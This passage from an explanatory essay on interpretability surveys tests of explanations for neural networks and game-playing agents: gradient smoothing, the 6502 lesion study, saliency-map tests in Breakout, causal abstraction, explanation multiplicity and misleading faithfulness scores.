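The researchers fixed this by smoothing the position. With smoothing, a cannon at column 60.1 appears 90 percent in column 60 and 10 percent in column 61, so even a tiny movement changes the pixels. The gradient for pushing right then fell entirely on the cannon. They also calculated which inputs would move the cannon to the right and got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which matches the game's controls.

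Attribution patching would have missed this edge, but pushing the joystick would have revealed it. The fix also depended on knowing where the gradient would fail, and in an unfamiliar agent nobody would know in advance which step needs smoothing.

Maier and colleagues say that the console is not yet a benchmark. They didn't compare explanation methods on it or study a learned agent, so their gradients explain only the console. Researchers could already use the console to score a sweep of a game's RAM. The JAX version can run about 3 million game steps per second on one graphics processor, so the 102,400 one-frame runs needed to flip every bit of RAM at 100 moments would take well under a second, not counting the time to restore saved games. Someone would still have to derive the true edges from each game's program, as Aycock and Copplestone did for parts of *Entombed*.

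### A chip that engineers understand

Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to the 6502, a chip that engineers understand at every level, to test how much of that understanding the methods could recover. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains one-bit adders made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors.

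Jonas and Kording's lesion experiment shows how a correct result can still mislead. Removing any one of 186 transistors stopped only one of the three games. Each was necessary for that game's first frame, but, as they warn, none is specialized for that game. Removing any one of about 1,565 others made no difference to any game, but the test ended at the first frame, so some of them may matter later.

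The other analyses also found real patterns:

| Analysis | Result | Why it didn't explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing transistors' activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few responded strongly to certain brightness levels | None of the five examples was directly involved in setting the brightness |
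| Correlating 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong ones across the group | Coordination alone doesn't identify a function |
| Averaging activity by region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
| Granger causality between regions | Some correct influences, some errors | Influence between regions doesn't show what they compute |
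| Reducing all activity to six components | Matches to the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These signals say little about how the chip processes data |

Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons. The games use many functions at once, so a lesion can't isolate any of them. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. None of the methods tests for a hierarchy, in which small parts form larger ones. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because the researchers could then have searched for one.

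The study is mainly evidence against relying on recordings. The lesions were its only interventions, and they had a single outcome, so the study doesn't show that a causal graph would have been useless.

Jonas and Kording partly share a more favorable reading of the results. Engineers used the wiring diagram and the known behavior of a transistor to build a simulation that runs the games, and the study depended on that simulation. Grouping transistors by their wiring also identified some simple functions. One group stores values in step with the clock, two mostly invert signals, and another controls when three registers send or receive data. So a complete map of the parts can reproduce a system and reveal its simplest functions, though it leaves the larger organization unexplained.

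### Editing Breakout to test an explanation

An explanation is more credible if it has passed a test that could have refuted it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that such tests were rare in research on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. Of the 46 claims about agents they collected from 11 papers that used these maps, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent mistook a diver for an enemy.

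In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the upper bricks. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests but does not establish the well-known explanation that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

If the maps reflect a general ability to recognize tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. Atrey and colleagues tested this with ToyBox, which has versions of several Atari games whose state researchers can edit. The bright area around the tunnel faded when they shifted the bricks to the left and became stronger when they shifted them to the right. When they mirrored the screen, the map wasn't mirrored to match. The brightness around the tunnel therefore depended on the tunnel's position.

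This refutes the explanation as a general claim about tunnels. It doesn't show that the agent never aims at them, because the researchers measured the maps and not the direction of the ball. The agent may have learned to aim at tunnels only where they usually appeared during training. Live runs starting from the edited screens could test this.

They also studied Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the score display was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure. They changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned different rewards under different changes, so the display does influence its play. But the score stayed about as bright on the maps, so no one could have told from them which changes would harm the agent. Moving enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on their brightness,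 contrary to the idea that enemies become brighter as they approach.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim based on a saliency map in three parts: what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behavior should result. Claims about a causal graph can take a similar form. Suppose an analyst thinks that unit J holds the ball's horizontal position and that the agent uses J to choose a direction. If the analyst moves the ball from the left of the paddle to the right but holds J at its old value, the agent should still move left. If the agent moves right, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

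They also recommend editing the game's state instead of its pixels, because pixel edits can produce screens that the game would never draw. Even a state edit can change more than the researcher intended. For example, moving the player's figure also changes its distance from every enemy.

### When a simpler graph explains a larger one

A graph with thousands of nodes may be correct but too large to understand. Causal abstraction is a precise standard for deciding whether a simpler graph accurately summarizes it. The experimenter needs a rule $\tau$ that translates the network's activations into the variables of the simpler graph, and a rule $\omega$ that translates interventions in the same way. The simpler graph passes if

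$$\tau(N_i(x)) = H_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))$$

$N_i(x)$ is the state that the network reaches from $x$ under intervention $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the simpler graph under the translated intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the simpler graph.

Take the Pong agent whose neurons hold $a_1 = p + v$ and $a_2 = p - v$, where $p$ is the ball's position and $v$ its velocity. Suppose a later unit computes

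$$K = \max(0,\ 2a_1 - a_2)$$

An analyst proposes that K is simply the ball's position three steps from now, $p + 3v$. The ball starts at position 10 with velocity 2, and the analyst makes three changes:

| Intended change | New $a_1$ | New $a_2$ | K in the network | $p + 3v$ in the simpler graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position to 4 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Velocity to −1 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Position to 4, velocity to −4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −8 |

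The third change reveals an error in the analyst's graph. The network predicts that the ball stops at 0, perhaps because there is a wall, but the graph lets it continue. Adding the wall to the graph would make all three rows agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests that agree when the replacement values come from other inputs. The Stanford AI Lab's post points out that a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score poorly on this measure, because it reaches the answers differently from how the analyst proposed.

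An engineer's description of the 6502 in terms of registers and adders should pass this kind of test. Changing a number stored in the chip's transistors should produce the same result as changing that number in the description. But the test can only check a description that someone has thought of. The Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that the number of ways to match a description's variables to parts of a large network is astronomical, so researchers use other methods, such as probes, to choose the most promising matches. They can also train a network to follow a chosen causal model, which gives them a test case whose mechanism is known in advance.

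### Several explanations that fit equally well

More than one explanation of the same network can pass such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic tasks and counted the explanations that met the usual standards. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for each of the two cases where only one input is 1.

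The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They also started from two methods of computing XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps under intervention. Both methods fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

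Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the size of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four tasks didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

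These networks are far simpler than a game-playing agent, and a circuit passed if it gave the right outputs for a handful of inputs. An agent has to act correctly in many thousands of situations, which should rule out many false explanations, though nobody has counted how many would remain. The result also applies to simplified explanations, not to the measured effects. If the units, moments and replacement values are fixed, a deterministic agent has exactly one table of effects. The ambiguity appears when someone selects a small part of that table or assigns meanings to the units.

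Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this is a problem. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Finding out what the network actually computes requires a stricter standard. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation either to account for all of the network's states, including a causal reason for leaving parts out, or to pass several independent kinds of test.

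*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits for the same behavior were not functionally interchangeable. This is evidence that the circuits it examined were not the same computation in different places.

### When the worse graph gets the better score

Researchers usually choose between circuits by a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the output matches that of the full network after they replace everything outside the circuit. The replacements can distort the result. Suppose an agent computes

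$$y = J \times G + 0.2L$$

where J and L both hold the ball's position relative to the center of the screen, which averages 0, and G is always 1. If the ball is at 10, $y$ is 12. An analyst compares a circuit that contains only J with one that contains only L:

| Circuit | Output with the other units at their means | Output with the other units at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Only J | 10 | 0 |
| Only L | 2 | 2 |

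J provides most of the output in normal play. But setting G to zero blocks J's signal, so the circuit with L comes closer to 12 and gets the better score.

Geng and colleagues measured how often such mistakes, which they call recovery gaps, occur with real scores. They started with known circuits for four language-model tasks and ten InterpBench tasks, and swapped some parts to create alternatives of the same size. For every pair of circuits, they checked whether the better-scoring one also matched more of the full model's answers on new examples. For one task, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, they counted valid completions instead.

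With resampled activations, the worse circuit got the better score in 4 to 8 percent of pairs on the language-model tasks. The median loss from these errors was one percentage point in performance. Other replacement values could be much worse. On the task with years, the error rate rose from 4 percent with resampling to 53 percent with zeros, and each wrong choice with zeros lowered performance by an average of 26 percentage points.

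The problem was more common among circuits found by automatic methods. With resampling, the worse of two circuits got the better score in 13 to 24 percent of pairs on the language-model tasks, depending on the method. Using a different score didn't solve the problem, and in some cases the worse circuit did better on three different scores.

To test whether the replacements caused the errors, Geng and colleagues selected 100 errors that also occurred on new examples and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, some set of restored signals made the better circuit score higher, and in 60 cases restoring about 5 percent of the possible groups was enough. They tried up to 50 sets per case, which made success easier, but a set counted only if it also worked on examples they hadn't used in the search.

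Their own measure of the better circuit is limited too, because it also relies on resampling and because a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. They don't offer restoration as a new score, because the restored signals could supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute by itself.

An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by also testing a proposed graph inside the intact agent. They change one or two of the graph's units, let the rest of the agent run normally instead of replacing everything outside the graph, and check whether the other units and the agent's moves change as the graph predicts.
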